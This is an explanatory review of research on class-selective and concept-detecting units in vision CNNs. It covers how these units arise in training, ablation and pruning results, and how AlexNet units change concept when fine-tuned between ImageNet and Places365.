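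Average selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6 it fell again within three to five epochs and then slowly levelled off, while in module 7 it stayed high. By the end of training it was about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5, 0.4 in module 6 and 0.7 in module 7. A unit with an index of 0.7 responds 5.7 times as strongly to its most activating class as it does on average to the others, compared with 1.7 times for a unit with an index of 0.25.

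Ranadive and colleagues also saved the network every 1,000 batches of 128 images. Selectivity had already risen after 2,000 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. The first object detectors in AlexNet took about ten times as many images to appear. This comparison is rough because the networks, datasets and measures all differ. But class preferences could plausibly come first, because a unit can prefer a class for its typical colour or texture without picking out any object.

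The early peak seen in ResNet-50 does not fully generalize to smaller ResNets. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, selectivity rose early only in modules 6 and 7. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that this is because these networks have fewer layers and far fewer units per layer.

To find out whether the network used its selective units, researchers set the outputs of one module's units to zero step by step, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and repeated the test at different epochs. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective units first did more harm in the early epochs than later on. Module 5 showed this less clearly. Removing units in random order did about the same harm at every epoch. In these three modules, it was always more harmful than removing the selective units first, possibly because a selective unit responds weakly to most images, so setting it to zero changes little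 for them. In module 7, removing the selective units first did more harm than random removal throughout training.

### What happens when selectivity is suppressed

Switching off units shows what a network relies on at that moment. To test whether training needs selectivity in the first place, Ranadive and colleagues used a method from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, which makes selectivity part of the training objective:

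$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity index of the chosen layers. Training reduces the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ pushes selectivity down and a positive one pushes it up.

With $\alpha = -20$ in modules 4 to 6, applying the penalty from the start (epoch 0) removed the early peak and clearly lowered both training and validation accuracy throughout. When the penalty started at any point from epoch 1 to epoch 5, the network did about as well as one without it. The sensitive period is therefore the first epoch. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also did worse when the penalty started at epoch 0 than at epoch 5.

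Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is essential to successful training, but another of their experiments suggests that losing the early peak delays learning without doing permanent damage. When they applied the penalty on selectivity for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20. It failed to recover over 60 epochs only when the penalty stayed on.

The harm also depends on the penalty's strength. At $\alpha = -1$, a network with the penalty from epoch 0 did about as well as one without it, and the harm became large only at −10 and −20. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9. If average selectivity were 0.4, a penalty with $\alpha = -20$ would add 8 to this loss, so it could compete with the classification task itself at the start of training. An equally strong penalty on some other property of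 the units would show whether the damage comes from losing selectivity in particular.

Leavitt and Morcos had already found that milder suppression does no harm and can help. They trained 20 networks for each setting and penalised selectivity from the start of training. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 at $\alpha = -1$, while test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy dropped below its original level only when $\alpha$ was more negative than −3.5. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy.

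In these networks, selectivity might have spread across combinations of units, where the index can't detect it. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The maximum fell as the penalty grew, so most of the selectivity was gone. But in the last two convolutional layers the maximum stayed about the same, so class information there may have remained in combinations of units.

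Increasing selectivity doesn't help either. Leavitt and Morcos found that even the smallest increase reduced accuracy, and a large one reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy to about 25%. Ranadive and colleagues got the same result when they increased selectivity only in the first epoch or the first four. They also found that raising or lowering selectivity made the network predict a few classes too often during the first epochs. They suspect that when units have no class preferences, the network has difficulty starting to learn and defaults to predicting a few classes.

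### Why selective units might form

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selectivity appears so early because the network is almost linear at first. In a linear network, each layer only takes weighted sums of its inputs, so together the layers can do no more than a single layer. A class preference in an early layer would then reach the output almost unchanged, helped by ResNet connections that let signals skip layers. All layers could learn the same crude shortcuts together. Once the later layers start computing something more complicated, the early layers no longer need to separate the classes themselves, and their selectivity falls.

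As evidence, Ranadive and colleagues compared layers in six networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two layers represent the same images as similar to each other. Module 4 was very similar to module 7 and to the output layer in the first few epochs, and much less so afterwards. This timing fits their explanation, but similar layers aren't necessarily linear. Skip connections could also make layers similar, because they copy signals forward. The researchers call their explanation speculation and say it is still unknown how early selectivity helps training.

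*Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) gives a different account, based on small simulated networks. It compares two activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's weighted sum into its output. With ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, training strengthened the preferences each unit had from its random starting weights. With tanh, a smooth and symmetric function, the units mostly came to separate the classes in the same way. The difference arises because only inputs that activate a ReLU unit change its weights, so a small initial preference grows.

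On this account, selective units are a by-product of the activation function and could form whether or not the network needs them. This explanation relies on the nonlinearity that matters little in the near-linear account. However, many of the preferences in these simulations were for particular inputs within a class, so they don't directly explain why selectivity for whole classes peaks in a ResNet-50.

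Untrained units have preferences that training could build on. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), simple image properties such as colour predicted the responses of an untrained network's units well. After training, the class labels predicted them better.

### Do trained networks use their selective units?

Morcos and colleagues found little connection between how selective a unit is and how much a trained network relies on it. They set units to zero one at a time and measured the effect on the test loss. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. The negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers. A ResNet-50 trained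 on ImageNet showed no clear relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that trying to understand networks by studying highly selective units may be misleading.

They also found that reliance on single units changes during training. In the network for handwritten digits, removing units started to reduce accuracy more when the network began to overfit.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) argue in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure when a unit is removed. They measured accuracy on each class separately in AlexNets and ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet and Places365. Unit 115 in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places365 responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy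 on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

The two results are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes with 200 validation images each, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Some classes also improve slightly when a unit is removed, which offsets part of the loss. For more than half of the conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, but no unit's removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

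Removing a more selective AlexNet unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but to reduce accuracy on the worst-affected class more. A unit's IoU with a concept also predicted damage to the worst-affected class, though less strongly than selectivity did.

The largest drop among 365 classes will always be partly due to chance, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test with random combinations of units in place of single units. Removing a random combination did less damage to its worst-affected class, so individual units are more specialised than random combinations. They also trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets to predict, from a unit's IoU scores alone, which class its removal would harm most. When tested on units from two other AlexNets, the classifier picked the correct class out of 365 for 38.7% of units.

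In a 2020 study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested groups of units in a VGG-16 network trained on Places365. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy for that class on the training images. They then removed the top units together and measured accuracy on held-out images. Single-class accuracy measured how well the network told the class apart from all the others, where guessing would score 50%.

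| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | Not given |
| 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the network recognises ski resorts mainly by a few things one would expect to see there. Results were similar for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

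Concept detectors differ from class-selective units, though. Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that units that matter to many classes have higher IoU with concepts than units that matter to one class or none. A snow unit, for instance, should help with any snowy scene, so its class selectivity could be modest. The experiments on class selectivity therefore don't show whether learning depends on concept detectors, and none of these studies suppressed such detectors during training.

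Most of the remaining disagreement is probably because the studies tested different layers and used different measures. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested the last convolutional layer, and Ranadive and colleagues also found that selective units were especially important in their last module. In earlier modules, Ranadive and colleagues measured only overall accuracy, which could have hidden damage to single classes.

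Leavitt and Morcos also emphasise that damage from removing a unit doesn't show that the network had to learn it, because a trained network has adapted to having all its units. If selectivity for beds had been suppressed from the start, the network might have found another way to recognise bedrooms. Removal can lead to the opposite error too, since removing one of several similar units may do no damage even if the network depends on what they detect. The amount of damage varies with the method of removal. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more harm than setting it to zero.

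### How the training method changes the detectors

If a network can solve its task with different sets of units, the training method should affect which ones form. Khan and colleagues saw this effect when they compared a normally trained ResNet-18 with one trained on distorted CIFAR-10 images, a method called adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had more colour units and far fewer units for the CIFAR-10 classes. Both networks trained for 40 epochs with otherwise identical settings.

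| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour units in layer 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Dog units | 15 | 1 |
| Car units | 11 | 3 |
| Cat units | 10 | 3 |
| Accuracy on normal images | 94.3% | 83.4% |
| Accuracy on distorted images | Close to 0% | 50.0% |

By epoch 10, soon after the two networks had diverged, the standard network already had many of its class units. Khan and colleagues think that object detectors often depend on fine detail, which small distortions disrupt more easily than colour. In adversarial training, a dog detector that relies on fine detail would cause errors, so training would tend to favour colour instead. This shift towards colour could also partly explain the lower accuracy on normal images.

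The same thing happens in larger networks. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) applied network dissection to ResNet-50s and found that adversarially trained networks had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than standard ones, but also a stronger shape bias. The number of texture detectors in a network is therefore a poor guide to whether its decisions depend on texture.

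Changes to training can affect how specialised units become even when the images stay the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained an AlexNet with a random half of the conv5 units switched off in every batch. The trained network had far fewer interpretable conv5 units, and removing any one of them did much less damage to the class it affected most. This is expected, because a network that can lose any unit during training shouldn't depend on a single one. Its accuracy was only 2% lower, and conv4 units became more important to particular classes. Batch normalization also made units less specialised, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues' finding that it lowers class selectivity but raises the total information that units carry about the classes.

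### Detectors in pruned networks

Two studies used pruning, which permanently sets some of a network's weights to zero, to find out how much of a network its detectors require. Both repeatedly trained a network, pruned it, and reset the remaining weights to earlier values. They differ in which earlier values they restored and when they labelled the units.

| | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
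|---|---|---|
| Weights pruned per round | 40% | 20% |
| Remaining weights returned to | Random starting values | Values from early in training |
| Units labelled | Before retraining | After retraining |
| Labelling method | CLIP-Dissect | Network dissection, IoU above 0.05 |
| Number of labelled units | Increased | Stable until 16.8% of weights remained |

In the ResNet-18 experiment by Khan and colleagues, described in the previous section, about 1.7% of the weights remained after eight rounds of pruning. The retrained network still reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 94.3% before pruning. Some units that had matched nothing after the first round matched a colour by the fourth, while the number of texture units fell.

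To explain the increase in labelled units, Khan and colleagues suggest that the pattern of zeros stores some of what the network learned, because pruning may remove the connections that interfere with a concept. They cite an earlier finding that pruning tends to remove weights that training was already moving towards zero. But untrained units often respond to colour, so any filter with most of its inputs cut off might look more like a colour detector. Pruning the same number of weights at random would distinguish between these explanations.

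Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, labelled the units of the pruned ResNet-50 after retraining to see whether pruning leaves interpretability unchanged, improves it by removing clutter, or reduces it by forcing the network to compress its concepts. In three networks with different random starting weights, the number of interpretable units and the number of concepts barely changed until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Both then declined gradually, at about the point where accuracy began to fall, and detectors for objects and scenes were the most likely to disappear. Apparently, the weights that a network can lose without becoming less accurate are also unnecessary for its concept detectors.

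This doesn't contradict the increase in the ResNet-18, which was for simple concepts in a network that hadn't been retrained. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) also found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and an automatic interpretability score (correlation 0.092). That score has its own problems, as it was low even for the output units, which represent known classes and should be easy to interpret.

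Frankle and Bau also checked whether individual units still detected the same concepts after pruning. With 89% of the weights pruned, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those had kept their concept. Roughly 55% of the original detectors therefore kept their concept, even though they had retrained the network from an early checkpoint with only a ninth of its weights. Part of a unit's eventual concept thus seems to be settled early in training, which fits the importance of the first epoch in the selectivity experiments. Retraining the full network from the same checkpoint and counting how many units change labels anyway would show how much of the remaining change is due to pruning.

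## What happens to units when a network is fine-tuned between ImageNet and Places?

Frankle and Bau retrained their pruned network on the same images it had already learned from. Fine-tuning on another dataset is a harder test of whether units keep their concepts, because both the images and the classes change. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNets from ImageNet to Places365 and from Places365 to ImageNet. In each direction, a little over half of the conv5 units kept their concept. One of the units that changed went from detecting dogs to detecting waterfalls.

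### The two experiments

The researchers fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes to recognize the 365 scene classes of Places365, and fine-tuned a second network from Places365 to ImageNet. In both runs they dissected conv5 at successive checkpoints. They used the same Broden probe images throughout, so any change in a unit's label must come from the network's weights.

There was good reason to expect fine-tuning to change the units. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from the last convolutional layer of several trained networks. Networks trained on Places did better on two scene datasets, while networks trained on ImageNet did better on an object dataset. The best features for one kind of image are therefore not the best for the other, so fine-tuning can improve performance by changing them.

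### Results for the whole layer

Fine-tuning converged faster than training from random weights and reached almost the same accuracy. The comparison is slightly inexact because the network trained from random weights used Places205, which is neither of the two target datasets. Fine-tuning helps accuracy most when the new dataset is small, and both ImageNet and Places365 have more than a million images, so it is unsurprising that it added little accuracy here.

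When a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places365, the number of unique object detectors first fell and then kept rising, while fine-tuning from Places to ImageNet made it fall slowly. The concepts that each network started with explain most of this difference. Zhou and colleagues listed these concepts in the workshop paper, and Bau and colleagues confirm in their conference slides that the Places figures come from an AlexNet trained on the 365-class version.

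| | AlexNet trained on ImageNet | AlexNet trained on Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors in conv5 | 49 (19% of units) | 81 (32% of units) |
| Different objects detected | 21 | 40 |
| Detectors per object | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Most frequent object | Dog | Water |
| Examples missing from the other network | Bicycle, cat | Bed, sink, stove, horse, waterfall |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on scenes produces more object detectors because a scene consists of several objects. A network that has to tell a kitchen from a laundry can use a stove detector, even though the training labels don't include stoves. Each ImageNet image is labeled with one main object, and more than 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a network trained on ImageNet benefits from many units for dogs.

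If fine-tuning moves a network towards detecting the concepts it would have learned from scratch on the new dataset, the number of unique object detectors should rise from about 21 towards 40 when an ImageNet network is fine-tuned on Places365, and fall from about 40 towards 21 in the reverse case. The curves match this, except for an early fall during fine-tuning on Places365.

The early fall is harder to explain. The number of unique detectors falls only when an object loses its last detector, so losing one dog unit among several would not lower it. Some objects with only one or two detectors must have lost them before enough new objects gained detectors to make up for the loss. One possible cause is the new final layer, which has to start untrained, so the corrections it passes back to conv5 may at first disturb the units more than they improve them. But the network that moved to ImageNet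 also needed a new final layer, and the researchers describe only a slow decline in that case. That decline could hide an early disturbance, or the cause could be something else. The workshop plot has a logarithmic time axis, so the fall may have been brief.

The drop in unique detectors after fine-tuning to ImageNet doesn't mean the network got worse. In the linear classifier test, a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet gave the best results on some object datasets, although it had fewer unique object detectors than the same architecture trained on Places365. For recognising dog breeds, a tenth dog unit may be more useful than the network's only stove unit.

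These curves also don't show how many units changed. The ImageNet network had 49 detectors for 21 objects, 28 more than one per object. If 19 of those 28 had each switched to a different new object, the network would have reached 40 objects without adding detectors. It could also have kept all 49 detectors unchanged and turned 19 units without an object label into detectors for new objects. Both changes would produce the same curve, and only the labels of individual units can distinguish them.

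### How many units kept their concept

Zhou and colleagues compared each unit's concept before and after fine-tuning.

| Direction | Kept their concept | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to Places365 | 139 of 256 (54%) | 117 |
| Places365 to ImageNet | 135 of 256 (53%) | 121 |

Far more units kept their label than would have by chance. If fine-tuning had given every unit a random label from 40 equally common concepts, about 6 of the 256 units would have kept their old label. Some labels are more common than others, which would raise this number, but nowhere near the observed 139. Fine-tuning therefore builds on the existing units rather than replacing them wholesale.

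The two directions also gave very similar results, even though the number of unique object detectors rose in one and fell in the other. The difference of four units is within chance variation. Even if each unit kept or lost its concept by an independent coin flip, the total would typically vary by about eight between runs.

The paper doesn't say whether these numbers cover only detectors (units above the 0.04 cut-off), as one would expect of a retention count. The kept and changed units add up to all 256 in the layer, so every unit seems to have had a concept both before and after fine-tuning.

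The analysis probably includes units that were not detectors both before and after fine-tuning, because it is unlikely that all 256 units were. Only 49 units of the ImageNet network were object detectors, so the other 207 would all have had to count as detectors of textures, parts, scenes, materials or colours. In the human evaluation of AlexNet reported in the same paper, raters accepted a description for only 194 of 256 conv5 units. The researchers presumably gave each unit its highest-scoring concept, however low the score.

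This matters for the meaning of "54%". Imagine that 150 of the 256 units had been real detectors and the other 106 had only weak labels. If all the weak units had kept their labels, just 33 of the 150 detectors would have kept theirs. If all the detectors that could be among the 139 were, 139 of the 150 would have kept theirs. Retention among real detectors could thus be anything from 22% to 93%. The upper end is more plausible than the lower, because a weak label has close competitors and changes easily. Still, the published totals do not show how stable well-matched units are. (A later section deals with label changes that arise by chance.)

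### Histories of individual units

For each direction, Zhou and colleagues show six units at the beginning and end of fine-tuning, and they plot the full history of two. The workshop paper also plots two units for each direction.

| Unit | Direction | Concepts in order |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | To Places365 | Dog (mostly white dogs), white, crystalline, waterfall |
| 136 | To Places365 | Dog, horse |
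| 144 | To Places365 | Dog, cow |
| Number not given | To Places365 | Green, baseball field |
| 132 | To ImageNet | Hair, dog |
| Several | To ImageNet | Various, then dog or parts of dogs |

Unit 15 is the best-known case. At first, the images that activated it most showed white dogs, though Broden has no "white dog" concept. The unit's label then changed to "white", then to "crystalline" and finally to "waterfall". Bau and colleagues also use a dog detector that becomes a waterfall detector as the example on their project page.

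In Broden's categories, this sequence goes from object to colour to texture and back to object. The same researchers had found no evidence that units change category in the network trained from scratch, but fine-tuning can evidently change a unit's category, or at least that of its label.

Unit 15's match to "white" may have been very weak. Broden assigns every pixel one of eleven colour names, so each colour covers 9.1% of pixels on average, while a unit's mask covers 0.5%. If white has average coverage, the IoU can be no higher than 0.5/9.1, or 0.055, even when the entire mask is white. To exceed the 0.04 threshold, about three-quarters of the mask would have to be white. If white covered more than 12.5% of Broden, no unit could exceed the threshold. The label "white" therefore probably marks a stage at which unit 15 no longer matched dogs well and didn't match anything else well either,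 and it doesn't show that the network needed a detector for white things. The same limit applies to the unit that started as "green".

Units 136 and 144 both began as dog detectors and became detectors for horses and cows. Zhou and colleagues note that many scene classes in Places, such as pasture and corral, contain these animals. Neither "horse" nor "cow" was among the 21 objects that the ImageNet network detected. The AlexNet trained on Places365 detects 40 objects, including "horse" but not "cow". So the fine-tuned network may not detect the same objects as a network trained on scenes from the start. It had a surplus of units for four-legged animals, and cows were perhaps the closest useful object for one of them to detect.

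The number 144 identifies the cow unit only within its own network. In Bau and colleagues' slides, unit 144 of the AlexNet trained on Places365 is a mountain detector with an IoU of 0.13.

When the Places network was fine-tuned on ImageNet, unit 132 changed from "hair" to "dog" early on, without passing through other concepts as unit 15 did. Many other units also became detectors for various kinds of dogs. Zhou and colleagues mention "ear" and "dog head" among the concepts in the workshop paper. The Places network already had dog detectors, so another one doesn't increase the number of unique detectors. If the unit was the only detector for its old concept, the number falls by one. This probably helps explain the slow decline in unique detectors during fine-tuning from Places to ImageNet.

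A label doesn't show what a unit does for the network. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this as a general objection to network dissection. For waterfalls, ablation experiments by Zhou, Sun and colleagues give some indirect evidence of what a unit does, because accuracy on the class "waterfall" depended heavily on a single unit. Removing unit 15 before and after fine-tuning would show whether its role in the network had changed along with its label.

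### Four kinds of change

The histories show four kinds of change, which can overlap. Zhou and colleagues describe units that switch their top label and, in the workshop paper, units with different concepts that converge on dog-related ones. The examples also show units specialising and splitting.

A unit switches whenever its top label changes. Every unit in the table switched at least once, and unit 15 switched three times. The published counts cover only switches, and they compare only the labels at the start and end of fine-tuning. A unit that switched and later returned to its first label would therefore count as having kept its concept, and unit 15 counts as one changed unit despite its three switches. The researchers also sorted the 117 changed units by how the new concept resembled the old one, as the next section describes.

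A unit specialises when it moves from a broad concept to a narrower one. The clearest example is the unit that went from "green" to "baseball field", since baseball fields are only one of many green things. But if the unit's strongest activations were already on lawns and playing fields before fine-tuning, "green" was a poor label for what it detected, and fine-tuning changed the unit less than the new label suggests.

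When a network trained on Places is fine-tuned on ImageNet, dissection would miss much of the specialisation one might expect. ImageNet requires the network to distinguish more than 100 dog breeds, so a general dog unit might well become a terrier unit. Dissection would count that unit as unchanged because Broden has a single label for all dogs. Zhou and colleagues refer to "various kinds" of dog detectors, but they base that description on looking at the images, not on the labels.

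Units 15, 136 and 144 are an example of splitting, because all three began with the label "dog" and each ended with a different one. This is a plausible result of moving from ImageNet, which has many dog breeds, to Places, where recognizing them is of little use. Nobody counted how many of the network's dog units changed labels and how many remained dog units.

The reverse, convergence, occurred when networks trained on Places were fine-tuned on ImageNet, and units with different labels all came to detect dogs. The papers do not quantify this change either. Trained networks commonly have several detectors for one concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* notes that up to 37 units of a ResNet match "airplane".

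The curves for the whole layer are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it. The number of unique detectors rose during fine-tuning to Places365, as it would if units split, but it would also rise if unlabeled units acquired labels. The number fell during fine-tuning to ImageNet, as it would if units converged, but it would also fall if units lost their labels and gained no new ones. A table with a row for each old label and a column for each new one would distinguish these cases. The researchers must have had the data for it, because they knew the concept of every unit before and after fine-tuning.

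### Why one label can't show two concepts

A unit could also start detecting a new concept without losing its old one. Network dissection would not show this, because it keeps only each unit's top label. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another network, that responds to both horses and dogs. Unit 136 could plausibly pass through a similar state or stay in it.

Suppose dogs and horses each cover 20,000 pixels of the probe images and the unit's mask covers 10,000. (These numbers are invented.)

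| | Mask pixels on dogs | IoU for dog | Mask pixels on horses | IoU for horse | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3,000 | 0.111 | 500 | 0.017 | Dog |
| After fine-tuning | 1,800 | 0.064 | 2,200 | 0.079 | Horse |

After fine-tuning, the unit scores above 0.04 for both dogs and horses, so it detects both by the method's standard. But the report of its history would still list "dog, then horse", just as it would if the unit had stopped responding to dogs.

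The unit's overlap with dogs can shrink even if it responds to dogs as strongly as before. The mask contains a fixed number of pixels, so if horses begin to activate the unit very strongly, the threshold rises and some dog pixels drop out of the mask.

Recording the IoU of every concept at every checkpoint would solve the first problem, and the plots nearly do this for a few units. Solving the second would also require keeping the threshold from before fine-tuning or measuring the unit's average activation on dogs. Either is easy for a few units, but a fixed threshold is a problem if fine-tuning changes the overall scale of a unit's activations.

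The same problem affects the 139 units that kept their concept. A dog unit that had begun to detect horses as well, but still matched dogs slightly better, would keep its dog label. Comparing labels may therefore overstate the change in some of the 117 units that changed concept and understate it in some of the 139.

### Limits of the experiments

The biggest gap is the lack of a control. A control would continue training the ImageNet network on ImageNet, for the same number of iterations and at the same learning rate, and count how many of its 256 units changed label. Without that count, we can't tell how many of the 117 label changes came from the move to Places365 and how many from the normal drift of a network that is still training.

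There is some reason to take drift seriously, because a network can lose nearly half of its labels with no change of dataset. In the pruning experiment by Frankle and Bau, roughly 55% of the original detectors kept their concept, although the network had seen only ImageNet. Pruning had also changed that network a great deal, so the similarity to the 54% here may be a coincidence. The AlexNet trained from scratch on Places205 may already provide a partial control. Its training continued on the same images for 2.7 million iterations after the baseline ended, so comparing its labels at the beginning and end of that period would give an estimate of drift.

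Both experiments were also run only once. Repeating them would be more informative than repeating training from scratch, where units don't correspond between runs. Every fine-tuning run would start with the same units, so one could check whether unit 15 always ends up detecting waterfalls. If it did, something in its original weights would make it suitable for waterfalls. If it detected different things in different runs, the order in which the network saw the images would matter more.

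These results cover only AlexNet's conv5 layer. It has 256 units, so a network that needs new concepts may have to convert old units. Zhou and colleagues also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 to 768 units. After training on Places365, the network had many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy, while a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. Fine-tuning might preserve more of the old detectors in a wider layer because it has more spare units, but this is untested because the wider networks were trained only from scratch.

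Colours and textures help a network recognise both objects and scenes, so one would expect the earlier layers, conv1 and conv2, to keep more of their concepts than conv5.

Later work covers other architectures but doesn't follow individual units. *From Colors to Classes* compares three vision transformers before and after fine-tuning on images of birds or blood cells, and finds that the late layers generally detect fewer different concepts afterward. It reports the number of concepts and the share of units in each category for a whole layer. Neither figure would change if ten dog units and ten horse units swapped concepts, so the two AlexNet runs are still the main evidence on what happens to single units when a network is fine-tuned between object and scene recognition.

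## Why does a unit's new concept often resemble its old one?

Zhou and colleagues took the 117 units that changed concept during fine-tuning from ImageNet to Places365 and sorted them by what the old and new concepts share. They found that for most of these units, the two concepts had some similarity, such as color. Unit 15, for example, went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, which have little in common with white dogs except their color.

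| What the two concepts share | Units | Share of the 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar type of shape | 47 | 40.2% |
| Similar texture | 31 | 26.5% |
| Similar colours | 18 | 15.4% |
| Similar type of object | 13 | 11.1% |
| No clear pattern | 8 | 6.8% |

In total, 109 units (93%) kept some resemblance to their old concept. Colour and texture together account for 49 units (42%), and shape alone for almost as many. There is no such tally for the 121 units that changed in the other direction. In their earlier workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues made the weaker claim that some changed units kept similar colours or textures.

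### How much the tally shows

The journal paper describes the types as depending on how similar the concepts are, but doesn't specify who judged the similarity, whether several people agreed, or whether the judges knew which concepts came from the same unit. Presumably the researchers sorted the units themselves and knew. They were more careful when they had human raters judge the unit labels. Those raters saw automatic labels mixed with human-written ones and didn't know which were which.

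The categories also overlap. A horse resembles a dog in object type, shape and often colour. Each unit appears in only one category, so the size of each category depends on an unstated rule for assigning such cases.

The total of 109 depends on how often unrelated concepts would count as similar, though not on that rule. Suppose two random concepts had a 25% chance of counting as similar in each of the four respects, independently. Then 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, of random pairs would be similar in at least one respect. With a 50% chance, it would be 94%, about what the researchers found. The real rates are unknown. A strict judge might find few similarities between random pairs, but "a similar type of shape" can be interpreted broadly.

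A shuffled control would measure this resemblance. One could pair each unit's old concept with a different unit's new concept, mix these pairs with the real ones, and ask raters how similar the concepts in each pair are without telling them which pairs are real. The raters should see the images that activate the units, because someone who sees only the words "dog" and "waterfall" can't tell that the dogs were white.

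Some of the resemblance may also come from units that hardly changed, because even a small shift can change a unit's label (see the next section).

### How training could produce the resemblance

The likely explanation is that fine-tuning starts from the old weights and changes each unit mostly through images that already activate it. Let $x$ be the list of values that a conv5 unit receives from conv4 at one position, and $w$ its weights. With the ReLU function, its activation is $a = \max(0, w \cdot x)$. If $L$ is the network's error and $\eta$ the learning rate, the update from this position is

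$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} -\eta \, \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial a} \, x & \text{if } w \cdot x > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A position where the unit is inactive doesn't change the unit's weights, even if detecting the pattern there would reduce the network's error. Where the unit is active and more activity would reduce the error, the update adds a small multiple of the input pattern to the weights. The old weights stay in place unless updates from other images reduce them.

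The layers above conv5 strengthen this bias. The update to a connection leading out of a unit is proportional to the unit's activation, so when the network learns the class "waterfall", the connections from units that already respond to waterfalls tend to grow fastest. Stronger connections make $\partial L / \partial a$ larger for these units, so their incoming weights change faster too.

Suppose a dog unit is becoming a waterfall unit and has only three inputs, for white, fur and vertical streaks, with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). A white dog is the pattern (1, 1, 0) and a waterfall is (1, 0, 1). Each update adds 0.3 times the waterfall pattern to the weights. It also subtracts 0.2 from the fur weight, because the unit's response to brown cows, (0, 1, 0), now causes errors.

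| | White | Fur | Streaks | Response to white dog | Response to waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| After 1 update | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After 2 updates | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| After 3 updates | 1.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

The unit now responds most strongly to waterfalls instead of dogs, so its label would change. Its response to white remains and has grown, because waterfalls are white too. The unit also responds more strongly to white dogs than before, although "dog" is no longer its label. Its fur weight stops at zero because brown cows no longer activate it.

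A second dog unit responds most strongly to brown dogs and has weights (−0.5, 0.9, 0.1). Its weighted sum for a waterfall is −0.4, so it doesn't respond, and waterfall images don't change it. Training would instead turn the first dog unit, which responds to white, into a waterfall detector.

In a real network the selection is less strict. A conv5 map in AlexNet has 169 positions, and the unit receives an update even if its sum is positive at only some of them. The brown-dog unit might respond to brown rocks beside the waterfall, and would then learn more about rocks. Most units can therefore learn something from a class, but each unit learns from the parts of the image that already activate it.

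### Tests in small networks

*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training reuses a specialised unit for a new task or activates an idle one. The researchers trained a network with two hidden units on two tasks in a row. In each task, the network learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with one hidden unit. The researchers could set the similarity of the tasks anywhere from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) by choosing the teachers' weights.

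After the first task, one unit had specialised to match the first teacher and the other was almost inactive. If the second task was identical, the network kept using the specialised unit. If the tasks were unrelated, the other unit learned the second task and the specialised unit ended up almost unchanged. If the tasks were partly similar, both units changed. Right after the switch to the second task, the specialised unit changed faster the more similar the tasks were.

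Lee and colleagues found the same tendency in a small network trained on images of clothing. They measured each unit's importance by how much the error rose when they masked its output. The more similar two tasks were, the more the same units tended to matter for both.

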